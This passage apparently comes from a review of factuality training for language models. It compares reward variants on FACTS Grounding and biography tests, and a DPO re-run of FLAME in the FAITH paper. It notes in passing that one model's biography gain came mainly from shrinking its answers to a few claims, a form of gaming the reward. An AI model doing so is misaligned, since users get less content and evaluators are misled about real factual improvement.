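Wang and colleagues obtained clearer gains with a version of the Meta team's reward that replaces precision with an all-or-nothing check. The gains were largest when the model had a document to work from. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 71%, averaged over two judges. On biographies written from memory, which are most similar to the other tests, that share fell from about 10% to 0.4%, although the untrained model's scores on that set may be unreliable. The DeepSeek model improved on those biographies, from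 0% to 16% according to one judge and 41% according to the other, but mainly because its answers shrank from about 13 claims to between three and five.

In the FAITH paper, Dong and colleagues also re-ran FLAME's approach, using DPO to train Llama 3 8B on preference pairs built by following FLAME. The model answered 64.3% of known questions correctly, compared with 61.5% after supervised training and 65.5% when the original model was given a few worked examples in its prompt. With Mistral 7B, DPO was slightly worse than supervised training. The questions called for short answers, whereas FLAME was designed for long ones, so this is more a test of how well the method transfers to short answers than a reproduction of its gain.
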